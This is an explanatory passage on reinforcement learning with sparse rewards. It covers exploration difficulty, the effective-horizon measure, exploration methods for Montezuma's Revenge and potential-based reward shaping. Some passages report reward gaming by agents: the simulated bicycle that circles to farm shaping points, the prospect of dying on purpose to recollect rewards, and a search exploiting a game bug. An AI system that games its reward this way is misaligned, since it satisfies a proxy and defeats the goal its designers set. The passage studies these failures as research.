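The 35-year wait depends on there being only one successful route. The docking robot, with its 18 moves, had as many possible sequences as a robot in a corridor of 18 doors, but tens of thousands of them ended on the dock, so it earned its pass/fail reward as often as once in 1.4 million episodes. For Hopper, even three possible torques at each hinge would give about 10^179 sequences in one second, or 125 steps. That number is a poor guide to the difficulty of a backflip, because many slightly different movements would count as a backflip.

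The calculation also assumes that the robot starts with no idea which door is right. Even a vague idea greatly improves its chance of success, because the advantage multiplies at every step.

| Chance of choosing the right door in each room | Chance of the reward in one episode | Average wait at 1,000 episodes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no knowledge) | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 17 minutes |
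| 75% | 1 in 315 | A third of a second |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | Less than a hundredth of a second |

A robot that can rule out two doors in every room needs minutes instead of decades to find the rewarded path. Developers rely on this kind of knowledge when they train language models with pass/fail rewards, because the models have already learned from text which steps are plausible.

Finally, the argument holds only if the right choice in one room doesn't help predict the right choice in the next. If the third door were correct in all 20 rooms, a robot that used the same door throughout an episode and switched to a new one in the next would need at most four episodes. Neural networks tend to respond alike to similar situations, so they can find such a pattern without being programmed to look for it.

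This has made some exploration methods appear better than they are. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2018), in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, distinguish two versions of a chain where one action moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. In the ordered chain, the same action is correct on every square. A network that begins to favour that action on a few squares soon favours it everywhere and suddenly solves the whole chain. In the randomised chain, the correct action is set at random for each square before training. Generalising then hinders the network, because what it learns on one square is often wrong on the next.

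Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) show in *Successor Uncertainties* that an agent can solve a chain while ignoring where it is, if the same action is right at every step. They analyse a method that draws a network's settings partly at random before each episode. A network with a single neuron prefers the same action in every situation, so it has an even chance of solving a chain of any length in its first episode. When Janz and colleagues randomised which action was right in each situation, the same type of method did no better than choosing at random.

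An agent can still solve a randomised chain if it can recognise its position and explores systematically. Moerland and colleagues trained networks to predict the range of rewards that might follow an action, and made the agent favour actions with a wide range. For an action that ended the episode, the predicted range soon narrowed to around 0, while the range for the action that led onwards stayed wider. These agents consistently solved a randomised chain of 100 squares, which has about 10^30 possible action sequences. A standard agent, which took a random action 5% of the time and otherwise the one it rated best, learned slowly on short chains and not at all on longer ones.

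*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) shows the same contrast in a randomised test called DeepSea. The agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row to earn a reward of about 1. Each correct step also carries a small penalty, so until the agent reaches the end, the only differences in reward favour the wrong action. With N = 20, random play needs about a million episodes on average to earn the reward. A standard agent failed in all ten runs of 10,000 episodes, as one would expect.

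Vashishtha also trained the agent on imaginary experiences in which any square might give a reward, and had it follow one policy throughout each episode. In all ten runs, the agent found the real reward after about 400 episodes. With N = 50, where random play would need about 10^15 episodes, it learned the task in about 1,900. Without the imaginary rewards, it failed in every run at N = 20.

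## When random exploration is enough: 155 game environments

In a corridor with one rewarded route, the number of episodes a random explorer needs grows exponentially with the corridor's length. The most common training algorithms also explore at random, yet they have learned many video games within a few million steps. To find out what makes those games easier than the corridor, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete map of each game, showing every situation the agent could reach and the result of every action there.

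Laidlaw and colleagues built such maps for 155 short environments, none of which involves chance, and called the collection BRIDGE. Of these environments, 67 come from Atari console games, 55 from Procgen (arcade games with computer-generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds with keys, doors and goals). A program tried every action in every reachable situation, and the largest maps contain tens of millions of situations. To limit the size of the maps, the researchers cut the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. In most of the Atari games, the agent chose an action only twice a second, so ten steps cover five seconds of play.

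### Judging an action by random play

A complete map lets us calculate an action's *random-play value*, which is the average reward an agent would earn if it took that action and then moved at random until the episode ended. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always picks the action with the highest random-play value earns the best possible score. Random play may score terribly in these games, as long as its average score is slightly higher after a good action than after a bad one.

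Laidlaw and colleagues then trained agents on every environment for up to five million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

| | PPO found a best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Highest random-play value is always a best action | 80 | 24 |
| Highest random-play value is sometimes a worse action | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments in the first row and 29% in the second. DQN, which learns to predict each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest predicted value, found an optimal policy in 117 of the 155 environments.

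These figures are not estimates of how often random exploration works in games generally, because Laidlaw and colleagues left out games with too many situations to map and any environment in which every sequence of actions earns the same total reward. The second rule removes games in which the first reward comes after the cut-off, some of which are likely to be hard for a random explorer.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives an example of how random-play values can mislead. A runner in a mountain race chooses between a ridge and a forest, and both trails fork halfway. On the ridge, one fork leads quickly to the finish, for a reward of 1, and the other ends in a chasm, for 0. In the forest, both forks lead to a slow finish worth 0.75 on average. If the runner picks forks at random, the ridge is worth 0.5 and the forest 0.75, so the forest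 looks better, even though a runner who knows which fork to take should choose the ridge.

An agent that keeps training on its own attempts can correct this mistake. As it learns to take the right fork on the ridge, the ridge becomes worth more than 0.5, and eventually more than the forest. Karwowski and Douglas prove that one idealised form of this retraining never lowers the average reward and approaches the best policy, as long as the agent starts with some chance of taking every action.

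### The effective horizon

Random-play values are useful to an agent only if it can estimate them from a reasonable number of episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the cost with a simple algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). In the corridor of 20 rooms with four doors each, it works like this:

1. GORP goes through each of the four doors in the first room *m* times, finishing every episode at random.
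2. It averages the total rewards for each door and fixes the best door as its first move.
3. It makes that move at the start of every later episode, tests the four doors of the second room in the same way, and continues until it has fixed all 20 moves.

With A actions and T steps, this takes T × A × m episodes of T steps each, or T²Am steps in all.

In the mountain race, this algorithm would choose the forest. GORP can avoid this error by testing every sequence of *k* actions, instead of single actions, before it starts to play at random. With k = 2, it tries both forks on both trails, finds that one of the four combinations earns 1, and chooses the ridge as its first move. This requires testing A^k sequences at each step instead of A actions, so the total rises to T²A^k m steps.

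The *effective horizon*, H, combines the two costs in one number:

H = k + log_A m

Here k and m are the values that minimize H while giving GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP then needs T²A^H steps in total. The worst case proved for the corridor grows with A^T, so a task with H much smaller than T is much easier than that worst case. Freeway, for example, has three actions. If GORP needs to look one step ahead and play 729 (3^6) random episodes for each action, H is 1 + 6 = 7.

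### Why a delayed reward need not be sparse

The corridor's three reward schemes show what H depends on. For each scheme, the table compares the robot's average reward after a right first door with its average reward after a wrong one, if it continues at random.

| Reward | After the right first door | After a wrong first door | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the complete route | 0.0000000000036 | 0 | About 20 |
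| 1 at each correct door | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| The same points, paid at the end | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |

If each correct door is worth a point, the right first door gives 1 point immediately, and the random moves after it add a third of a point on average, so GORP can identify the right first door with a single episode per door. GORP would do the same if all the points were awarded at the end, because it compares the totals of whole episodes.

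The robot can learn from a late reward if the reward still depends on which door it chose, so delay alone doesn't make the corridor hard. Under the first reward, a robot that acts randomly after choosing a door almost always earns 0, whichever kind of door it chose.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare H with an older measure, the effective planning window, which is the number of steps ahead an agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. For the corridor, the window is 1 when the points come immediately and 20 when they come at the end, so the measure does not distinguish delayed rewards from sparse ones. H was smaller than the window in 82% of the BRIDGE environments. Delay can still hamper particular training methods, as it did for Molinghen and Lenaerts' laser-crossing teams.

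The table also shows that the property found in 104 environments does not guarantee an easy task. Even in the corridor with a single reward, the right door has the highest random-play value. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same is true of all tasks with no randomness, a pass/fail reward at the end, and actions that branch like a tree, so that no two routes lead to the same situation. In such a task, the random-play value of an action is the probability that random moves will succeed after it. This probability is above zero whenever success is still possible, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest value never makes success impossible.

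The proof doesn't limit how small those probabilities can be. All five of BRIDGE's Maze levels have the property, but Laidlaw and colleagues' upper bounds on their effective horizons range from 1.3 to 40.3. When an agent has nine actions to choose from, a bound of 40.3 offers no practical guarantee. Tasks like these may account for some of the 24 environments where the property holds but PPO failed.

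He and colleagues used their theorem to design a method for training language models to solve maths problems. On seven tests, mostly of mathematics, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with their method and 41.1% with the best standard one. This supports the method but is weak evidence for random exploration, because the practice answers came from a pretrained language model and not from randomly chosen words.

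### What the measure predicts

Across BRIDGE, the effective horizon was a good predictor of which environments take longest to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the number of steps it implies with the number PPO needed, in the environments PPO solved. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. For DQN it was 0.74. The worst-case formula's correlations were only 0.24 for PPO and 0.15 for DQN. PPO's and DQN's own results correlated at 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did.

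In Freeway, where the player scores only when a chicken gets across the road, the worst-case formula greatly overestimates the training needed. For the first 50 steps of the game, with three actions at each, it gives about 10^25 training steps, but PPO and DQN both found a best policy in under 1.5 million. The upper bound on H for this version is 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps, and a tighter calculation lowers the bound to 8.1, which gives about 18 million. Even the tighter estimate is more than ten times too high, but the worst-case formula is too high by a factor of around 10^19. In this version, the action with the highest value under random play is always a best action, presumably because a chicken that has already moved forward is more likely to get across by random moves.

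Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a harder test, checking whether the measure can predict the effect of changing the reward while the game stays the same. They made 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was modest, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the older planning-window measure did better, at 0.70.

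The effective horizon predicted the size of the change less accurately, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Measures that ignore rewards, and so predict no change, were typically off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. This means the extra rewards usually made little difference to training time, and the effective horizon often predicted too large an effect or the wrong direction. The comparison also covers only environments that the algorithm solved both with and without the extra rewards, so it leaves out the cases that matter most to a designer, in which an agent learns nothing until someone adds a reward for progress.

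### Games with an element of chance

GORP learns a fixed list of moves, which fails if the same moves can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to games with chance. They modified the same 155 environments so that, at each step, there was a 25% probability that the game would ignore the agent's choice and repeat its previous action. In more than half of these versions, choosing the action with the highest value under random play still got the agent at least 95% of the way from the worst score to the best possible one.

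The new algorithm, SQIRL, also begins with random play. But an agent in a game of chance may never see the same situation twice, so SQIRL can't average repeated attempts from one place. Instead, it trains a neural network to predict the eventual reward from the situation and the action, relying on the network to predict sensibly for similar situations. It then fixes its policy for the first step, collects more random play from the second step onwards, and repeats the process for each later step. When it needs to look further ahead, it uses the network's predictions for later steps to improve those for earlier ones.

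SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. This suggests that ordinary algorithms rely on much the same information as SQIRL. However, SQIRL had an advantage because its designers searched for the best k and m separately in each environment. They present it as a way to understand the standard algorithms, not as a replacement for them.

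### Random search on walking robots

BRIDGE contains only games with a short list of actions, so it doesn't cover robots such as Hopper, whose torques can take any value within a range. Mania, Guy and Recht studied such robots earlier, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), which tested a very simple method on six standard tasks where simulated bodies learn to move forwards.

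Each of their policies was a table of weights rather than a neural network. The table for Hopper had 33 weights, one for each combination of the 11 observations and three torques. Training started with every weight at zero. The algorithm drew a random change to the whole table, ran one episode with the change added and another with it subtracted, and compared the two total rewards. After several such pairs, it shifted the weights towards the changes that had produced higher rewards. The best version also rescaled the observations and ignored the least successful changes.

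This method reached a standard score on Hopper in about 2,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 for TRPO, a policy-gradient method that trained a neural network. On Ant, a four-legged body, it needed 20,800 episodes, while TRPO needed 73,500. It was slower than TRPO on Walker2d, a two-legged body, taking 24,000 episodes compared with 14,250. On a simulated humanoid, it earned the highest average reward that Mania and colleagues had found in the literature.

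"Random search" here is quite different from trying sequences blindly, because the rewards determine which random changes the algorithm keeps. The method worked because the walking rewards are dense. Almost any change to the weights makes the body move a little further or fall a little sooner, which changes the total reward. With a pass/fail reward for a backflip, the weights would almost certainly stay at zero. On four of the tasks, Mania and colleagues also removed the points for staying upright during training, but kept them when measuring the final scores.

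Mania and colleagues took their results mainly as a criticism of how researchers tested algorithms. Like others in the field, they had first reported averages over three training runs, with settings chosen to suit each task. When they repeated the training 100 times, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on five tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. They also pointed out that published training times leave out the episodes spent finding good settings, and warned that such simple policies and local exploration might not be enough for harder tasks.

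### Where the measure fails

The short episodes in BRIDGE matter because the upper bound on the effective horizon can rise sharply in longer ones. Freeway's bound is 9.1 for 70 steps but 55.4 for 100. For Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, it rises from 17.3 for 50 steps to 114.9 for 200. Some of this increase may come from loose bounds, since Freeway's falls again to 30.3 for 200 steps, but bounds this large are no use for predicting training time. Nobody can map a full-length game, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared the algorithms directly on seven Atari games with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. GORP scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games and higher than only one of them in another three. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that any of the algorithms found an optimal policy.

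The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, the ability to use in one situation what an agent learned in another. In a 30-step version of Pong, a table-tennis game, GORP needed more than 80 million steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. GORP had to work out each step separately. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the two neural networks learned to hit the ball and then reused that skill in every rally.

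Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, found that the omitted factor can matter more than everything the measure includes. They trained DQN on many variants of four games, including Freeway and Breakout. The agent saw an image of the game in some runs and received a list of numbers giving the objects' positions in others. The rules, rewards and effective horizon were the same in both cases.

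They then tried to predict how much reward the agent would miss during training from the effective horizon, two other measures of difficulty, the type of game and the form of the input (an image or a list of numbers). Together these explained only 9% of the variation. Separate predictions explained about 60% for agents that received numbers and about 30% for agents that received images. This test differs from the rank correlations on BRIDGE and covers fewer kinds of game, so it doesn't overturn them. In Freeway, only the form of the input had a statistically significant effect. DQN did better with images in Freeway and Breakout, and better with numbers in a simple grid world.

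## Montezuma's Revenge: searching better without changing the task's reward

In the Atari 2600 game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through rooms full of ladders, ropes and deadly traps. The player scores mainly by collecting keys and jewels and opening doors, and gets no points for the climbing and jumping in between. For about a decade, researchers have used the game as a standard test of learning from sparse rewards. Much of their work has kept the game's scoring unchanged and looked for better ways to search, rather than adding rewards for steps such as climbing down the right ladder.

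### The first key

The first points come from a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, list five things Joe must do to reach it: climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, count about 70 decisions, each a choice of joystick action.

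An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so there are about 10^88 possible sequences of 70 actions. Many of them lead to the reward, unlike in the corridor. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, or about nine hours of play at the usual four frames a step. The chance is low because Joe has to get past every obstacle in the same attempt. If he had a one-in-ten chance of passing each of the five obstacles, he would reach the key about once in 100,000 attempts.

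DQN, the algorithm that first learned many Atari games from the screen alone, never scored above zero on Montezuma's Revenge, according to Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023) in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Poor exploration may not be the only reason. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that even a random agent leaves the first room every few million steps, and that later general-purpose algorithms reliably averaged about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. An average human player scores 4,753. Beyond the first room, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

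### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for reaching situations that are new to the agent. At each step, the agent trains on

r = e + i

where e is the game's points and i is the bonus. Strictly speaking, this does change the reward. But the designer doesn't need to know anything about ladders or keys to write it, and the bonus should fade as the agent gets to know the game.

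In a small world, i can be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current situation. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. In a video game, nearly every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so almost every count would be 1.

Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks to estimate how familiar a screen is. The first has random settings that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers by training on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers, which is small for screens like those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

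With this bonus, a PPO agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 without it. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one longer run found them all. Training took nearly two billion frames, about a year of continuous play. An agent that received the bonus but none of the game's points still found more than half the rooms, and it had to collect keys to see what was behind the doors.

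The researchers let the agent's future bonuses continue past "game over". Otherwise, a failed jump could end the agent's chance of earning more bonuses, and it might never try a risky one. They didn't do the same for the game's points, because an agent could then repeatedly collect an early reward by dying on purpose and starting again.

Earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for failing to predict the next screen. Such an agent can get stuck in front of anything unpredictable, which is called the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw this in Montezuma's Revenge when they used *sticky actions*, the random repeats of the previous action that Laidlaw and colleagues also added to their games. An agent with the older kind of bonus went back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, and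 it averaged 400 points. RND avoids this problem because its random network always gives the same output for the same screen.

Once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay unfamiliar because they are hard to get into.

The agents also rarely finished the first level. It has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player must leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The bonus for keeping a key was too small to make up for those points, so the game's own reward steered the agent away from finishing the level.

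### Starting next to the key

Salimans and Chen, then working at OpenAI, avoided most of the search by changing where episodes begin. They recorded about 15 minutes of their own play, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500. Training then went backwards through the recording:

1. Start 1,024 copies of the game from moments near the end of the recording.
2. Train the agent with PPO on the points it earns from there.
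3. When at least a fifth of the attempts score as well as the recording did from the same moment, move the starting point a little earlier.
4. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

In the first room, the agent begins right in front of the key and needs a single jump to reach it. Next it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope.

In the chain of 20 squares, an agent that starts on the first square and moves at random needs about 1.1 trillion episodes to earn the reward, because the odds at each square multiply. An agent that starts on the last square needs about four. If it learns the right action from that one success, it can start a square earlier and will again need about four episodes, because it already knows what to do afterwards. Working back to the first square this way takes about 80 episodes in total. By the same reasoning,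 the five obstacles in the first room would take about 50 attempts at one-in-ten odds, instead of 100,000.

Real training needs more than one success per step, but backward starts save time in the same way. Salimans and Chen tested a chain with two actions per square. When the agent started from the first square, training time grew exponentially with the length of the chain. With backward starts, it grew quadratically, because a longer chain has more actions to learn and each success takes more steps.

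The agent scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. It was trained to earn as many points as possible rather than to copy the recording, so it could pick up diamonds that the players had missed. It also used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, too long to repeat, so the researchers couldn't say how reliably the method works. With sticky actions, the average score fell to about 10,000. The method worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

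The recording matters a great deal because a person had already found the way through the game. Developers have since applied the same idea to language models by starting them partway through a worked solution.

### Returning before exploring

A family of algorithms called Go-Explore finds its own route to learn from. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier methods failed for two reasons. The first is *detachment*, in which the agent loses track of promising places. For example, it might explore a little way to the left, use up the bonuses there and then find new ones to the right. It may never return to the unexplored rooms on the left, because no bonuses remain to lead it back. The second is *derailment*, in which the agent fails to get back to a distant place because it keeps taking random actions on the way. In a game with this many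 traps, it will probably die before it arrives.

The first version, which *Go-Explore* (2019) describes, keeps the return and the exploration apart. In the later version for Atari, the search works as follows:

1. Shrink each screen to a coarse grey image, and treat all screens with the same image as one "cell".
2. Choose a cell from the archive of those found so far, favouring promising ones.
3. Restore the saved state of the game at that cell.
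4. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous one 95% of the time so that Joe keeps moving in one direction.
5. Add any new cells to the archive. If the search has reached an old cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, save that route instead.

This search produces a list of actions without training a neural network to play, and the list works only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time. Ecoffet and colleagues then used the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy with backward starts and sticky actions. The policy averaged 43,791 points, almost four times the previous best under those conditions. Go-Explore also beat the average human on each of 11 games that were hard to explore or that earlier agents had played worse than people did.

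When the researchers defined the cells by Joe's room, his position, the level and the keys he held, instead of by the coarse image, the average score rose by a factor of 40 to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. A person had to supply this better description of the game. The search also favoured cells where Joe had more keys, which comes close to rewarding progress, but this affected only where the search resumed, not what the final policy trained on. *TopoExplore* (2026) still defines its cells this way for Montezuma's Revenge, reading the information from the game's memory.

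A physical robot can't be restored to a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need saved states, because it trains a policy to travel back to a chosen cell. With the same description of the game, this version averaged 97,728 points.

They also tried the original approach on a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with an exploration bonus based on the same cells as Go-Explore also found none, and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore found a way to reach each of the four shelves, two behind latched doors, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

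### Counting a miss as a success

*Hindsight experience replay* lets an agent learn from failed attempts without searching for new places. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a puzzle. The agent sees a row of bits (ones and zeros) and a target row. At each step, it flips one bit and receives a reward of −1 until the rows match. With 50 bits there are about 10^15 possible rows, so a bonus for new rows doesn't help because there are far too many to visit.

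Suppose the agent starts from 00000 with the target 11010 and ends at 01110. Every step has earned −1, so the attempt contains no information about which flips were good. Hindsight replay stores the attempt twice, once with the real target and once with 01110 as the target, so the second copy ends in success. The agent's network takes the target as an input, and flipping works the same way whatever the target is, so what the agent learns about reaching 01110 helps it reach 11010. DQN solved puzzles of up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with hindsight replay.

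Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position, all with pass/fail rewards. The standard algorithm failed at all three tasks, but with hindsight replay it solved them almost perfectly. An exploration bonus produced some progress, but only on sliding. The researchers then replaced the pass/fail reward with several that depended on the object's distance from the target. Training failed on every task, with or without hindsight replay, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. They suspect that penalties for moving the box the wrong way discouraged the arm from moving it.

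In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios et al. (2025) add the method to AlphaZero, an algorithm that searches through possible moves before it acts. They find that the number of relabelled attempts matters most. The agent struggles to learn from sparse rewards if there are too few, and becomes less stable if there are too many.

Hindsight replay suits tasks in which almost any outcome could have been the goal and the same skill serves many goals. If an agent pushes a box and it stops ten centimetres from its target, the agent can still learn from the attempt how to move a box. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the goal is a high score. If Joe dies beside the skull, the agent could count the attempt as a successful trip to the skull, and this might help it learn to move around the room. But hindsight replay only treats places the agent has already reached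 as goals, so the agent would learn nothing about what lies past the skull and have no reason to go further.

### Doubts about the bonuses

Researchers often tuned their methods on Montezuma's Revenge and then reported record scores on the same game. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues compared several bonuses, using the same improved version of DQN and 200 million frames of training for each. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. A 2016 bonus, based on an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar screens, reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer ones. On five of six other hard games, the bonuses did no better than occasional random actions. On easier games, the 2016 bonus usually made the agent worse, while RND only matched random actions.

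This comparison was somewhat unfair to RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues used its bonus without the other parts of the method, and trained for about a tenth as long as Burda and colleagues had. The comparison is still good evidence that a high score on this game doesn't predict success on others. Catacora Ocana and colleagues agree, and add that RND does poorly where irrelevant things move in view or where the agent has to retrace its steps.

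One remedy for irrelevant novelty is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. The agent then earns nothing for watching television static, because it can't learn to predict it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests such a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Its agent made real progress within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

A more basic objection is that RND may not work by seeking novelty. Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, in *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, trained an agent in a small grid world with RND's bonus as its only reward. In some places the bonus fell to nearly zero and later rose again, which a measure of novelty would not do. The agent also earned only 0.25 of the bonus per episode after 35 episodes, while an agent that moved at random would have earned 5.95.

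They then replaced the bonus with random rewards unrelated to novelty, which they redrew from time to time. Across 13 Atari games on which RND does much better than plain PPO, random rewards achieved over 70% of the improvement. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that uses a different set of random rewards in each episode and gives the agent's network an input that identifies the current set. This method scored higher than RND overall on 57 Atari games. An arbitrary reward may help simply because it makes the agent head somewhere for a while instead of wandering back and forth near the start.

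But on Montezuma's Revenge, the first of these methods achieved only 22% of RND's improvement. Novelty seems to matter more in this game than in most, which is another reason not to generalise from it.

### The game in 2026

The best recent score without knowledge of the game comes from Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Like Go-Explore, their method searches first and trains a policy afterwards. It runs copies of the game in groups, taking short bursts of random actions in each copy. When Joe dies in one copy, the program restarts that copy from the state of the group's leader. The leader is the copy with the most points, and ties go to the copy whose screen is least familiar by RND's measure. If Joe dies in every copy, the program returns the whole group to earlier saved states. After the search, the method uses backward starts to train a policy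 from the best routes.

The search failed without the measure of unfamiliarity. So RND's prediction error can be useful for choosing where to search next, even if agents are bad at maximising it as a reward.

The table compares average scores, all with sticky actions except the human's.

| Player | Help beyond the screen and the points | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 2,497 |
| Average human | None | 4,753 |
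| PPO with RND | None | 8,152 |
| Backward starts | Human recording, saved states | About 10,000 |
| Go-Explore | Saved states | 43,791 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | Saved states | 196,312 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | Saved states, plus Joe's room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The methods near the bottom differ from RND mainly in what the researchers let them do. An agent that can return to a saved state after every death has a much easier problem than one that must replay the game from the start.

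Mhammedi and Cohan also trained a simulated robot hand to open a door, hammer in a nail and move a ball, using only camera images and a reward for finishing. The trained policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials. During the search, though, they added a point for first touching the right object. On Montezuma's Revenge, they had to count an extra situation as a death to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game.

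Progress has been slower for agents that play a single copy of the game without saved states. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns routines, such as going right and down a ladder, and can then choose a whole routine as one decision. It learns them from how the screen changes as it plays, without using the points. A handful of routines can replace the roughly 70 separate decisions needed to take Joe to the first key. Some routines learned in the first room also worked in rooms the agent had never seen.

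Wayfarer did better on Montezuma's Revenge than the other agents in Lintunen and Machado's comparison. But on five of the ten difficult Atari games tested, including this one, no agent beat the human reference score after 200 million frames per game. On Pitfall, no agent of Wayfarer's kind has yet scored above zero, while Mhammedi and Cohan's method averages 101,972 points with the help of saved states.

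## A bicycle and a racing boat that went in circles: intermediate rewards and their errors

Researchers who worked on Montezuma's Revenge mostly improved the agent's search without changing the game's points. A designer who knows roughly how to do a task can instead add intermediate rewards for progress towards it, which is known as *reward shaping*. This is often the quickest way to fix a sparse reward, but an agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards without ever doing the task.

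### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. At each step, the agent chose one of nine actions. It had to keep the bicycle upright while steering it to the goal. A beginner falls over long before it has ridden a kilometre, so a reward for arriving would have been very sparse. Randløv and Alstrøm borrowed shaping from animal training, where a trainer first rewards rough approximations of a trick.

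Klassen (2016), in the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of what went wrong. In the first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose the agent earned one point for each metre it got closer to the goal. A circle with a radius of 30 metres is about 188 metres long. On one half of it, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer and earns 60 points, and on the other half it moves 60 metres away but loses no points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the ride. After 17 laps, or a little over three kilometres, the circling bicycle has earned 1,020 points and can keep earning more.

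Circling earns about a third of a point per metre, compared with one point for riding straight, so it is better only in the long run. The agent may have learned to circle partly because a beginner that can barely balance is more likely to manage a wide, steady turn than a straight kilometre.

Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal by using one neural network to balance and another to steer. About 20 years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to do both without shaping.

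### Rewarding a change of position

An obvious repair is to subtract a point for each metre the bicycle moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is an estimate of how promising that situation is. Whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives its usual reward plus

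F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Many training procedures multiply a reward by γ once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference and F is the change in potential.

Suppose γ is 1 and a ride passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The added rewards come to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

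Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the ride ends where it began, s_T equals s₀ and the sum is zero, however many laps the agent completes.

The same cancellation leaves the best policy unchanged. If the designer gives a potential of zero to every situation in which an episode can end, the added rewards for any complete episode sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this number because it depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so policies that were nearly as good as the best one remain so.

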